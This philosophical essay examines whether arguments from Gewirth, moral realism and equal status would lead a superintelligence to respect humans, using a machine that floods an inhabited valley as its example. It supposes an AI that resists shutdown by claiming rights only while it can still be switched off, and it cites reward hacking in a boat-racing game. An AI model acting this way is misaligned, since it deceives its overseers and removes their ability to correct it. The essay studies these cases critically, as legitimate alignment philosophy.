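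The machine might reply that it has rights because it is superintelligent, which the farmer is not. In an appendix to *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth answers people who base their rights on merit, race or profession. If the machine's rights depended on its superior intelligence, it would have to accept having no rights without that intelligence. But by step 4 it must claim those rights simply as an agent. Gewirth adds that being an agent is "an absolute quality, not varying in degree". The argument from general reasoning needs this, because a further threshold above the human one would then make no difference to these rights. But Gewirth's answer works only if step 4 is sound.

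### From needing something to having a right to it

Gewirth defends step 4 by arguing that an agent who denied having a right to freedom and well-being would contradict itself. The agent would also have to deny that other people ought to leave its freedom and well-being alone. It would then have to accept that others may take them away, and so that it may go without them. But it has already accepted that it must have them.

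In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams discusses a similar argument about freedom. He agrees that rational agents need freedom, and that if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give every other agent the same right. But he doesn't see why I have to claim a right in the first place. If I were making rules, I wouldn't make one that allowed others to interfere with me, but I might not make any rules at all. We can often infer that a legal code permits what it doesn't mention, but if there is no code, we can't infer anything from silence. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who wrote of a tiger attacking him, "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

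A superintelligence could take the same attitude. It could guard its power supply against saboteurs without thinking they were violating its rights. It wouldn't contradict itself, because it would never have said they were permitted to cut the power.

Gewirth had anticipated this objection, and he answered it again when the philosopher Martin Golding raised it. He imagines an amoralist who can save his own life only by taking some action. The amoralist has to accept that he ought to take it, and therefore that he ought to be free to take it and that everyone else ought not to stop him. He must regard their restraint as something they owe him, which amounts to claiming a right.

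The problem arises when the argument moves from what the amoralist ought to do to what other people ought to do. A footballer taking a penalty ought to aim for the corner, but it doesn't follow that the goalkeeper ought to let the ball in. Gewirth could reply that this second "ought" is also prudential, and means only that it would suit the footballer if the goalkeeper stood still. That is true, but it gives the goalkeeper no reason to stand still.

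Gewirth also points out that people can claim rights against someone who never agreed to any rules with them, as slaves have done against their masters. But those slaves were surely making a moral claim, that their masters were wronging them, and Gewirth needs a claim that even an amoralist has to make.

The philosopher Deryck Beyleveld has defended Gewirth for decades. His 1991 book on the argument classified the criticisms it had received and blamed them largely on misunderstanding. In *Williams’ False Dilemma* (2013), he says that Williams is wrong to start from the fact that agents want to be free. Beyleveld starts instead from the principle that anyone who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. He argues that an agent who rejected this principle wouldn't understand what it is to act for a purpose. Since freedom and well-being are necessary for every purpose,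 he concludes that every agent ought to defend its own, whatever else it wants.

Beyleveld's version answers another of Williams's objections, that if I could claim a right to freedom because I want it, I could equally claim a right to succeed in all my projects. On this version, the machine has no right to the Earth, because it needs electricity for any project but needs an Earth full of computers for only one.

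Beyleveld then considers what an agent could think about other people interfering with its freedom and well-being against its will. It could think that they must interfere, that they have a right to, that they must not, or that no rule applies. The agent ought to defend itself, so it can't accept that they must interfere or have a right to. Williams would choose the view that no rule applies. Beyleveld rejects this too, because the agent has to oppose the interference and this view would leave it free not to.

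This doesn't seem to follow. Imagine two shipwrecked sailors clinging to a plank that can hold only one. Each may think that he ought to hang on as hard as he can and that no rule forbids the other from pulling the plank away. His own reason to hang on doesn't depend on what he thinks the other is allowed to do.

### From my right to yours

Even if the machine claims a right, it may mean only that its purposes require others to leave it alone. As with Korsgaard's argument, it can then admit that the farmer's purposes require the same of it and still flood her house. If it means that others owe it their restraint, it owes her the same. But Gewirth has to show that the machine must make this stronger claim, and its need for electricity is not enough to show that.

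Beyleveld tries to close this gap by arguing that the machine and the farmer have the same reason to defend themselves, not just similar ones. Each ought to defend its own freedom and well-being because it is an agent. The machine must therefore recognise that being an agent gives someone authority over their own life, and it can't respect that authority only in itself. If it replied that its reason was being this particular agent, it could no longer make sense of there being other agents.

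But people can have the same reason to do opposite things. Every lawyer's reason to defend her client is that he is her client. Opposing lawyers in a case can both understand this without either having to help the other's client.

Beyleveld also argues from an example with two agents, Albert and Brenda. As an agent, Albert has to accept that Brenda ought to defend her freedom and well-being. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must see his own agency as the reason she ought to, and so can't consistently override her will. Beyleveld seems to confuse why Albert has to believe something with why it is true. An agent may have to believe that causes have effects in order to plan anything, but causes would have effects whether or not Albert was an agent.

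Williams also explains why being good at reasoning about facts might not make anyone impartial. When I ask what I should think about a question, I am asking what anyone with my evidence should think. There is one truth for all of us to find, so good reasoners try to make their beliefs agree. But when I ask what I should do, I am asking about my own action, which will depend on my desires. I can step back and reflect on those desires, but they are still mine, and reflecting on them doesn't make me care about everyone else's. A superintelligence could therefore reason with perfect impartiality about physics without being at all impartial about who gets the river.

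### Checking the argument by computer

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, the computer scientist András Kornai (2014) points out that no superintelligence could square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it was and whatever it wanted. He hoped that Gewirth's argument could be turned into a formal proof, and suggested that morality might then bind AGIs in the same way.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published such a proof in October 2018, written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that, like Lean, checks every step by computer. In the original version, each agent must accept that it has a right to its own freedom and well-being. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must accept that every agent has this right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes the work. A standard laptop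 can verify the whole proof in under a second. They also used a program to find a simple imaginary situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all their assumptions hold. This shows that the assumptions don't contradict one another.

To make the argument valid, they had to add or spell out several assumptions.

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one. It follows that agents can recognise one another as agents.
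- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and it is possible, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone is interfering with something exactly when it isn't possible.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about necessary goods. The commented proof, *Theory GewirthArgument*, describes it as the weakest premise its authors could find that would make the argument work. But it starts with something that is good for a particular agent and ends with an obligation that isn't relative to anyone. By this reasoning, electricity is good for the machine, so the machine ought to have it, and so nobody ought to cut it off. Williams denies that other people's obligations follow from an agent's needs in this way, and the proof assumes this step without arguing for it.

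The assumption about interference is also odd, because it implies that if an earthquake made it impossible for the farmer to have freedom and well-being, somebody was interfering with them.

Isabelle can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. It would verify a proof that began with "All superintelligences are kind" and "This machine is a superintelligence" and concluded that the machine is kind. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they aim to show that computers can represent and reason with complex ethical theories, not to defend Gewirth's. *Safety without alignment* (2023), which builds on Kornai's proposal, concludes only that the principle binds any human or AGI "if we accept Gewirth's argument".

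### What would a contradiction cost?

If the argument did work, a machine that flooded the valley would be contradicting itself. Kornai concedes that the pain of this is "relatively mild" and that agents live with contradictions all the time. His comparison with geometry fails because no machine could square the circle, whatever it believed, but one that ignored Gewirth's principle would still succeed in cooling its computers.

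A contradiction about who has rights would not necessarily ruin the machine's other reasoning. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but real reasoners don't draw every possible conclusion from what they believe. An accountant who thinks everyone should pay their taxes, and who hides some of his own income, can still add correctly. Similarly, the machine's beliefs about rivers and concrete could be entirely consistent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller even chose a logic in which one can still work out what someone ought to do after breaking an obligation.

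A machine that disliked contradictions could stop claiming rights for itself instead of granting them to us. Gewirth would say that no agent can consistently do this. But as Stirner's tiger shows, the machine could give up the claim and still defend itself just as fiercely.

Kornai also worries that a machine might not recognise us as agents, since humans so often ignore the principle themselves. In *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025), a set of slides, he suggests that agents can identify themselves by declaring that they can set their own goals, and that making this declaration submits them to Gewirth's principle. He thinks it wouldn't be hard to turn language models into such agents. We could certainly make the declaration to a superintelligence, but if it made the same declaration to us, we would learn only that it knew what to say.

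### An agent that nobody can stop

People claim rights partly because others can hurt them. A superintelligence that could defeat any attack might see no point in claiming them. Gewirth can reply that the claim follows from needing freedom and well-being, not from the danger of losing them. The formal proof does assume that every agent could lack them, because in its logic nothing can be obligatory unless it could fail to happen. But this only has to be possible, not likely. A superintelligence would run on hardware that could break, so it would meet this condition.

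The machine's power still makes step 4 easier for it to reject. Gewirth's amoralist starts talking about what others ought to do when something threatens his life. If nothing could seriously threaten the machine, it would have little use for a rule against interference, unless it could gain something by bargaining with us. Williams points out that without a law, whether others "may" interfere with me comes down to whether they can, which depends partly on how strong I am.

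A superintelligence may not start out that strong, however. While its developers can still switch it off, it might tell them that they have no right to. If it meant this, then, like the AGI that complains of being enslaved, it would owe the farmer the same restraint. But it might be saying this only to keep itself running, and drop the claim once nobody could switch it off.

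## Moral realism: would a superintelligence discover that humans matter, and act on it?

Korsgaard and Gewirth tried to show that a machine's own goals commit it to respecting us. Moral realists don't need that result, because they believe there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If they're right, flooding an inhabited valley could be wrong whatever the machine's goal is. A superintelligence that is better than we are at discovering truths would perhaps discover this one too.

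In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström points out that his Go-playing machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway. He thinks the most promising way to escape this problem is to suppose that three claims are all true, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

1. There are objective moral truths.
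2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any such agent that learns them is compelled to act on them.

Häggström concedes that if all three are true, they defeat most of his argument that a paperclip maker would keep its goal. He is sceptical, and remarks on how benign a universe would be if its laws of nature guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter tried to make things better.

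Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines a similar argument whose third premise is weaker, namely that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason or a motive to do it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), a survey of philosophical questions about AI and morality, defines this kind of internalism as a necessary link between moral judgment and "at least a minimal motivation". If moral knowledge compelled the machine to act, the people in the valley would be safe as long as closing the dam was wrong. But other motives could outweigh a minimal motivation, so the machine might still close the dam.

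### The popular version

A less technical version of the argument is popular online. It starts with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Anyone who thought clearly would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and a mind millions of times cleverer than ours would also see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Such a mind would have to learn a lot of mathematics to take over the world. Since mathematical truths, like moral truths, aren't physical things, a mind that can discover them should be able to discover moral truths too.

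Supporters add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but we expect better biologists to accept it.

They are right about imagination, but the comparison with mathematics is weaker. If the machine gets its calculus wrong, its dam may burst, so it has a reason to get calculus right whatever its goal. It has no such reason to get morality right, because being wrong about whether paperclips are worth making wouldn't hinder it in making them. A computer also can't check an argument about what a machine owes people the way it can check a mathematical proof. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also compares moral truths to theorems, which humans, AIs and extraterrestrials could all prove. But she concludes only that realism would give humans and AIs "a decent chance" of agreeing, because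 what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are open questions.

Parfit's example is also a problem for the popular version. The man has all the facts and doesn't contradict himself, so if Parfit is right to call him irrational, getting better at finding facts and removing contradictions wouldn't make him rational. He would also need the ability to see what is worth wanting. A superintelligence might have this ability, but we can't infer this from its skill at engineering.

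### What do philosophers think?

According to Dung, the premises are reasonably popular among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65.35 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18 per cent did so for internalism. If we treat these shares as probabilities and assume the two views are independent, multiplying them gives about a 27 per cent chance that both are true.

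This would be a mistake, partly because the views aren't independent. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of metaethicists who hold both views only if realists are as likely as everyone else to be internalists. Dung says it is clear that realists are more likely to be externalists, who deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. This makes sense, because if judging an act to be wrong always moves people, the judgement looks more like a desire than a belief about facts that don't depend on anyone's desires. The two percentages add up to 106.53, so at least 6.53 per cent of metaethicists must hold both views, and at most 41.18 per cent can. Given what Dung says, the real figure is probably below 27 per cent.

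Even if we knew the exact share, it wouldn't be a probability. If 27 out of 100 doctors think a patient has malaria, the chance that they are right depends on how reliable such doctors are, which we can find out by comparing their past diagnoses with blood tests. We have no comparable way to check answers in metaethics. The argument also requires that moral truths be knowable, which the survey didn't cover.

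Häggström thinks we should give the Tall Order some probability between zero and one, but he doesn't suggest a figure and says it is unclear how to assign probabilities to such claims. He concludes that the possibility that the Tall Order holds makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Being good at ethics

Dung argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals even if realism and internalism are both true. He first accepts that it might be better than us at moral reasoning because it would be better at reasoning in general. It could write the best ethics papers and give the best answers to questions about what people ought to do. But the orthogonality thesis is about a machine's goals, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no motive to follow its own moral advice.

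Like Häggström, Dung thinks a superintelligence would also have no motive to start wanting something better, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had. But people do seem to change their final goals, so he has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a cause. More convincingly, he also suggests that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if goals and reasoning are mixed together in humans.

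### The amoralist

Internalism is supposed to connect moral knowledge to motivation. Dung notes that many internalists accept only a conditional version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet the condition. But he grants the unconditional version to give the argument its best chance.

The standard objection to strong internalism is the amoralist. A professor of moral philosophy might be able to explain exactly why it is wrong to rob a blind man, and give her students excellent advice, yet feel no reluctance to rob one herself. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that someone like her could exist but deny that she sincerely judges robbery to be wrong. Perhaps by "wrong" she only means "what other people call wrong", or perhaps she hasn't fully grasped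 the concept.

Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen to a mind that studies ethics. Similarly, bachelors are unmarried by definition, but they can still marry. We just stop calling them bachelors when they do. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

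Internalism makes the motivation premise true by definition, but it also makes the recognition premise harder to establish. To show that a superintelligence would recognise our moral status in the internalist's sense, we would have to show that it would care about us, which is what the argument was meant to prove. An optimist could reply that a superintelligence would know the moral truth, and that a machine which can't make sincere moral judgements doesn't really know it. But internalists say the professor fails to make moral judgements because her judgements don't move her, and making her cleverer might not change that.

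### Is a small motive enough?

Even if the machine makes a sincere moral judgement, and so has at least a weak motive to spare the valley, it might not act on that motive. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that people can feel compassion for the homeless without forming any plan to help them. Sekatskaya also stresses that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to meet it, since moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken by anyone who is free to obey them.

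Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives one reason a weak motive might be enough. As people get richer, each extra house or holiday adds less to their lives, but each extra chance to do good may be worth as much as the last. Someone with enormous wealth and only a weak wish to do good might therefore spend nearly all their money on doing good. For the same reason, a superintelligence with the resources of a solar system might spare one valley.

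But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think we can rely on this, because people can have selfish desires that are never satisfied, such as a desire to own ever more galaxies. A paperclip maker is like this, since it wants the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. They also estimate that billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their total wealth, but give only about $50 billion to philanthropy.

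### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that a mind needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks current AI research gives some reason to doubt that it does. Developers train most leading systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to get more of a numerical reward. They can train a system to become excellent at getting almost any reward, as long as it doesn't receive the reward too rarely.

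A system can become very good at earning a reward even when the reward leads to pointless behaviour. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* describes a system that developers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It learned to collect points by driving in circles, crashing into obstacles as it went, and never finished the race, which its designers had wanted it to do.

Dung assumes that the reward determines the system's goal. This is reasonable in his sense of "goal", a pattern in the system's behaviour, but Sekatskaya describes how training could produce a system with an internal objective that differs from the one its designers specified. This possibility makes a machine's goals harder to predict, but not more likely to be moral.

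Dung himself raises a more serious doubt. A racing game requires a narrow set of skills, whereas a superintelligence would have to solve many kinds of complex problems in the real world. He leaves open whether developers could train a mind to solve them with almost any reward. If only certain rewards would work, a superintelligence could have only certain goals. He also isn't sure that the argument applies to systems trained in other ways, since some philosophers doubt that such systems have goals.

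### Do we learn morality along with everything else?

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, a machine with high general intelligence might also be sensitive to moral considerations, and this sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities.

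Railton's evidence comes mostly from children. At nine months, infants can work out people's goals from their actions. In their second year, they try to help adults, even strangers, who are struggling with a task. Three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton thinks children learn all this in much the same way as they learn language and how objects move, by forming expectations and correcting them. Knowing whether a push was an accident, for example, helps a child both predict what someone will do next and judge what they did. Brain imaging also suggests that moral judgement relies on a network that people use to remember, imagine the future and infer what others are thinking.

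He also argues that much of human intelligence is social. A two-year-old on her own solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, but she can join others in a shared task and divide the rewards. This cooperation let people develop languages and pass on knowledge.

Railton cites psychopathy as evidence that moral and general abilities can fail together. He points to research showing that psychopaths, though often imagined as cold and brilliant, have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans.

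Railton's evidence makes it plausible that a superintelligence would understand morality, but is much weaker evidence that the superintelligence would care. A psychopath's poor impulse control might explain both his bad planning and some of his bad behaviour, but a machine could have good impulse control and still be indifferent to people. Railton also mentions people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others. He replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one, and that no known human community consists mainly of people who behave this way. But a superintelligence could exploit the community we have already built, or build one out of copies of itself.

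Railton says that an artificial system could simulate other people's feelings without sharing them if it could model their inner states accurately and give their goals "intrinsic weight" when it made decisions. A machine would have to learn to model the people in the valley to predict or persuade them, but it wouldn't have to give their goals any weight, just as a good con man can understand his victims very well without caring what they want.

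Even a machine that learned to care about morality might learn the wrong morality. The psychologist Greene (2017), replying to an earlier paper by Railton, argued that very sophisticated learning can still produce systematically misguided moral intuitions.

### Would the moral truth favour humans?

If a superintelligence knew the moral truth and acted on it, our safety would depend on what that truth was. Häggström considers hedonistic utilitarianism, according to which we should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. If this is true, a superintelligence should turn as much matter as it can into what Bostrom calls hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the superintelligence would replace us.

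In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe would become hedonium, but we would keep the Milky Way. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Häggström points out that we might be able to impose such a compromise if the Tall Order were false, because we could then choose the machine's values. If the Tall Order were true, the machine would do whatever morality required, and hedonistic utilitarianism would require it to convert our galaxy too.

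Dung says in a footnote that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. He may be right, but this is very different from the hope that a superintelligence would respect us as fellow general reasoners. For a hedonist, the ability to reason matters only as a means to pleasure. So an optimist can't rely on realism alone, but must also show that the moral truth includes something like the worth premise.

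According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Parfit and Peter Singer are more optimistic, and hope that a capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to substantive moral insight. In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories, including Kant's, agree with one another, as if their supporters were climbing the same mountain on different sides. If so, a superintelligence might reach the same moral conclusions by starting from any of these theories, but it would first have to be motivated to look for them.

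Singer's view would give the residents less protection than Kant's. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that evolution gives us reason to doubt our egoistic values but not the principle of universal benevolence. A universally benevolent machine would count the residents' interests equally with everyone else's. It wouldn't flood their homes for a trivial benefit, but it might if its computers could prevent enough suffering elsewhere.

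Arguments from evolution could also undermine the belief that humans matter. In an example from Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If natural selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth, we may be in the same position. A superintelligence could apply this argument to our belief that humans have a high moral status, since evolution might have led us to believe it whether or not it was true. Dale and Saad note that such an argument could leave us without justified beliefs about how humans compare morally with AIs. More ambitious versions cast doubt on all moral knowledge, and so on the second part of the Tall Order. The same doubts would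 apply to the moral beliefs of a machine that learned them from human writing.

Sekatskaya adds that an AI would be morally obliged to disobey its instructions if it discovered that they conflicted with the moral truth. Disobeying would help the residents if the AI had been told to flood the valley, but hurt them if it had been told to protect them.

### Would different minds converge?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the future could be close to the best achievable if AI systems ran society, converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, examines how likely such convergence is among whoever holds power after AGI arrives.

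The essay distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. Alice might help the poor because she cares about them, and keep helping them even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and change her plans if she learned that she had been wrong about what that was. The moral truth would change a machine's behaviour only if the machine had this second kind of motive. But such a machine would also stop protecting humans if it decided that something else was better.

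Forethought's essay argues that widespread convergence is unlikely whether or not realism is true. If realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange. If externalism is also true, they could accept this view without being motivated to act on it. If internalism is true instead, they might prefer not to find out what morality requires, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

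A paperclip maker that expected moral judgements to change its goal should avoid making any, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. Internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them, could therefore make a superintelligence less likely to find out that humans matter.

If realism is false, minds might still converge on the same moral views, but Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect it. People agree about a lot today partly because they haven't reflected for long. Two people who start walking from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who became utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain would produce them most efficiently.

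Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. They point out that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do any of this, and humans slaughter roughly 200 million of them each day. The people in the valley could argue and protest, but a strike wouldn't achieve much if the machine didn't need their work.

Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a possibility between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. As a superintelligence reflects, its goals might change and eventually become stable. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could end up with almost any goals, and if the Tall Order is right, it would always end up with the true morality. But there might be a limited number of stable sets of goals, each reached by minds whose initial goals were close enough to it. Developers would then have to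 find out which of these sets were good for humans and ensure that a machine started close enough to one of them. Language models might start closer because they learn from human writing, but a careless developer could still give a machine the wrong initial goals.

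## Which humans would be protected, and how strongly?

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and a superintelligence respects general reasoners, that respect might not protect the people in the valley. The superintelligence reasons far better than any of them, so it might think that it matters more than they do. A few dozen of the four thousand residents are babies, and others have advanced dementia or severe cognitive disabilities, so it might not see them as reasoners. It might even decide that the best way to honour reasoning is to use the valley to make more reasoners.

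### Equals above a line

Some people reason much better than others, but few of us think that better reasoners matter more. Philosophers who base moral status on reasoning have to explain why moral status doesn't rise with reasoning ability. Floris (2023) calls this problem the variations objection in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*.

Many of them borrow Rawls's answer, which relies on what he called a range property. You have a range property if you have some quality to a degree that falls within a certain range. Adulthood is an example. A ninety-year-old is much older than a nineteen-year-old but isn't more of an adult, and each of them gets one vote. Andersson explains in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* that Rawls treated being a moral person the same way. You need at least a minimal sense of justice, which Rawls believed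 "the overwhelming majority of mankind" to have, and having more doesn't raise your status.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan applies this idea to humans with enhanced minds. According to Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan thinks that if technology made somebody much better at practical reasoning, the result would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". A superintelligence would then be an extremely clever person with the same moral status as the residents.

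Critics ask why the line should matter so much when the distance above it doesn't matter at all. If we respect people because reasoning is valuable, better reasoning should presumably earn more respect. Andersson answers this well for one part of morality, the fair division of what people produce by cooperating. The line matters there because people above it can understand and keep to the terms of cooperation, and someone who does this brilliantly isn't owed a bigger share than someone who does it adequately.

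But Andersson says a similar defence would be highly implausible for morality as a whole, and the residents are worried about losing their homes, not about their share of a joint project. The machine might also cooperate mostly with copies of itself, on terms no human could follow. By Andersson's reasoning, the residents would then have no claim to a share of what the copies produced.

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, argues that a person's status is, and should be, socially constructed to depend on whether they fall within the range, not on how able they are. This rule is sensible for humans because without it they would have to keep ranking one another. But if a society decides where the range begins, a society run by machines could choose a different threshold.

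### A second line

Agar thinks there could be "post-persons", beings whose moral status is higher than ours. Once you pass what he calls a strong threshold, no further improvement changes your status. Once you pass a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary a lot, but each gets the same lessons as the others until they improve enough to move up. Perhaps all humans are in an intermediate class of moral status. This is compatible with the equality we recognise among ourselves, because no human is far enough ahead of the rest to need another class.

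Buchanan finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing unless somebody can say what it would depend on. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to say. If the status depended on some form of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which you don't really understand unless you can produce the key steps of the proof.

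Agar's positive argument is inductive. We already know of three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. There is no limit to how good practical reasoning can get, so he thinks there is probably a fourth level above ours.

Three cases are not many, and a rock, with a status of zero, hardly counts as one. The difference between sheep and people also seems to depend on an ability that sheep lack, holding one another to account, and Agar gives no independent reason to expect another ability like that. If Deutsch is right that humans can understand anything that can be understood, Agar also loses his explanation of why we can't describe the higher status. But Deutsch's claim is also a conjecture, so we can't rule out a second line above us.

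Some philosophers think Buchanan's own approach leads to a higher moral status for radically enhanced persons. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons is committed to this conclusion.

### What a higher status would permit

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve, but he still thinks it would be wrong to create them because of what they could justifiably do to us. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few innocent people to save a very large number. Agar follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in concluding that even our strongest protections come in degrees, so post-persons could have stronger protections than ours, and in an emergency we would be sacrificed first.

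Agar worries more about what he calls "supreme opportunities", chances to gain a great benefit by sacrificing someone. We let scientists experiment on monkeys, but we don't let them perform lethal experiments on people, however useful the results would be. Agar considers two explanations for this protection. People may have it because they are capable of practical reason, in which case they would keep it whoever else came into existence. Or they may have it only because nobody ranks above them, and would lose it as soon as somebody did.

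He favours the explanation based on rank because we seem to let each kind of being use the kinds below it, as when we feed carrots to rabbits and test medicines on monkeys. But carrots and monkeys also lack practical reason, so these examples fit the other explanation equally well. Many people also think the experiments on monkeys are wrong.

If Agar is right about rank, being above the same line as the machine won't help the residents. The machine could agree that they are persons and that no person may flood another's home for a benefit, but still flood their homes because it is above a second line and they are not. Cooling its computers would count as a supreme opportunity. To rule this out, a defender of the argument from general reasoning has to show either that there is no second line or that a being above it must still respect everyone above the first.

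Agar thinks we should defer to cleverer beings' sincere judgements about moral status, including whether there is a second line, as a moderately talented student defers to better mathematicians about whether 0.999... equals 1. But a superintelligence would be judging its own case, and its moral judgements would be much harder to check than a mathematician's proofs.

### One person or a million?

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being could matter more than a human. It might have vastly more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. It might have so much more that it differs from us in kind, which may be necessary because, as he points out, we don't give extra weight to people who feel more joy than others. Or it might have a capacity we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency.

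Treating people equally means counting each person once, which is easy with humans because they have separate bodies. An AI might split into a hundred copies that live apart for a week before some of them merge again. Schwitzgebel says there may be no fact about whether it deserves the consideration due to one person, a hundred or some number in between.

This could be a serious problem for the residents even if the machine sincerely believes in equality. If it ran a million copies of itself, and each copy wanted the river, the four thousand residents would be a tiny minority. They would be safer under a rule that forbids sacrificing one person for the benefit of others, however many. But that rule comes from a particular view of what equal respect requires, which not everyone who believes in equality accepts.

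### People who may not be general reasoners

A newborn baby can't keep an agreement, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to. If only general reasoners have moral status, it is hard to see why a superintelligence would owe these people anything.

Rawls included children because they have the potential to become moral persons. Deutsch might count babies as reasoners already, since he thinks people begin revising their inborn desires straight away. Neither approach clearly covers someone with a permanent, severe mental disability. Andersson accepts that such a person would have no claim to distributive justice in Rawls's sense, but might have other claims of justice, such as one to humanitarian help. Andersson also discusses the philosopher Christie Hartley, who argues that people with severe mental disabilities do cooperate with others, because they respond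 to them and contribute to family life. Hartley is right, and the point is important, but a machine with no family might not recognize that contribution.

Some philosophers base moral status on capacities that are present but incomplete. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* notes that even this standard requires some mental life, such as sentience. Others say that belonging to humanity is enough, which would include everyone with a severe disability. But the argument from general reasoning was meant to persuade a machine that doesn't belong to humanity and has no special loyalty to it. If belonging to a species can give someone moral status, the machine could equally base moral status on belonging to its own kind.

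Sentience is a much simpler way to include babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, because babies can suffer and so can nearly everyone with such a disability. But pigs can suffer too. If only sentience mattered, a baby might have no stronger claim on a superintelligence than a pig does, which would leave her poorly protected unless the machine treated pigs much better than we do. A defender could combine the two grounds, so that sentience gives a being some status and reasoning gives it more. The baby would still have less protection than her parents, and most people don't believe she should.

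### Caring about sentient life

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, proposed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that people feel empathy for animals because our brains model others with the same circuits they use to model ourselves, since that is most efficient. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings for the same reason.

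Sutskever's guess that people predict others by using themselves as a model is reasonable, but a machine may be so unlike us that this method would predict us badly. It would then be more efficient for the machine to model us separately. Sutskever also assumes that the AI will be sentient, and he concedes that human empathy for animals is arguably not big enough.

Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them. If there were one quadrillion, today's eight billion humans would be about one sentient being in 125,000. He wasn't sure that caring about sentient life was the right aim for anyone who wanted humans to keep some control. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also wanted a way to cap the strongest systems' power, because we might not like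 what an extremely powerful AI did if it cared single-mindedly for sentient life.

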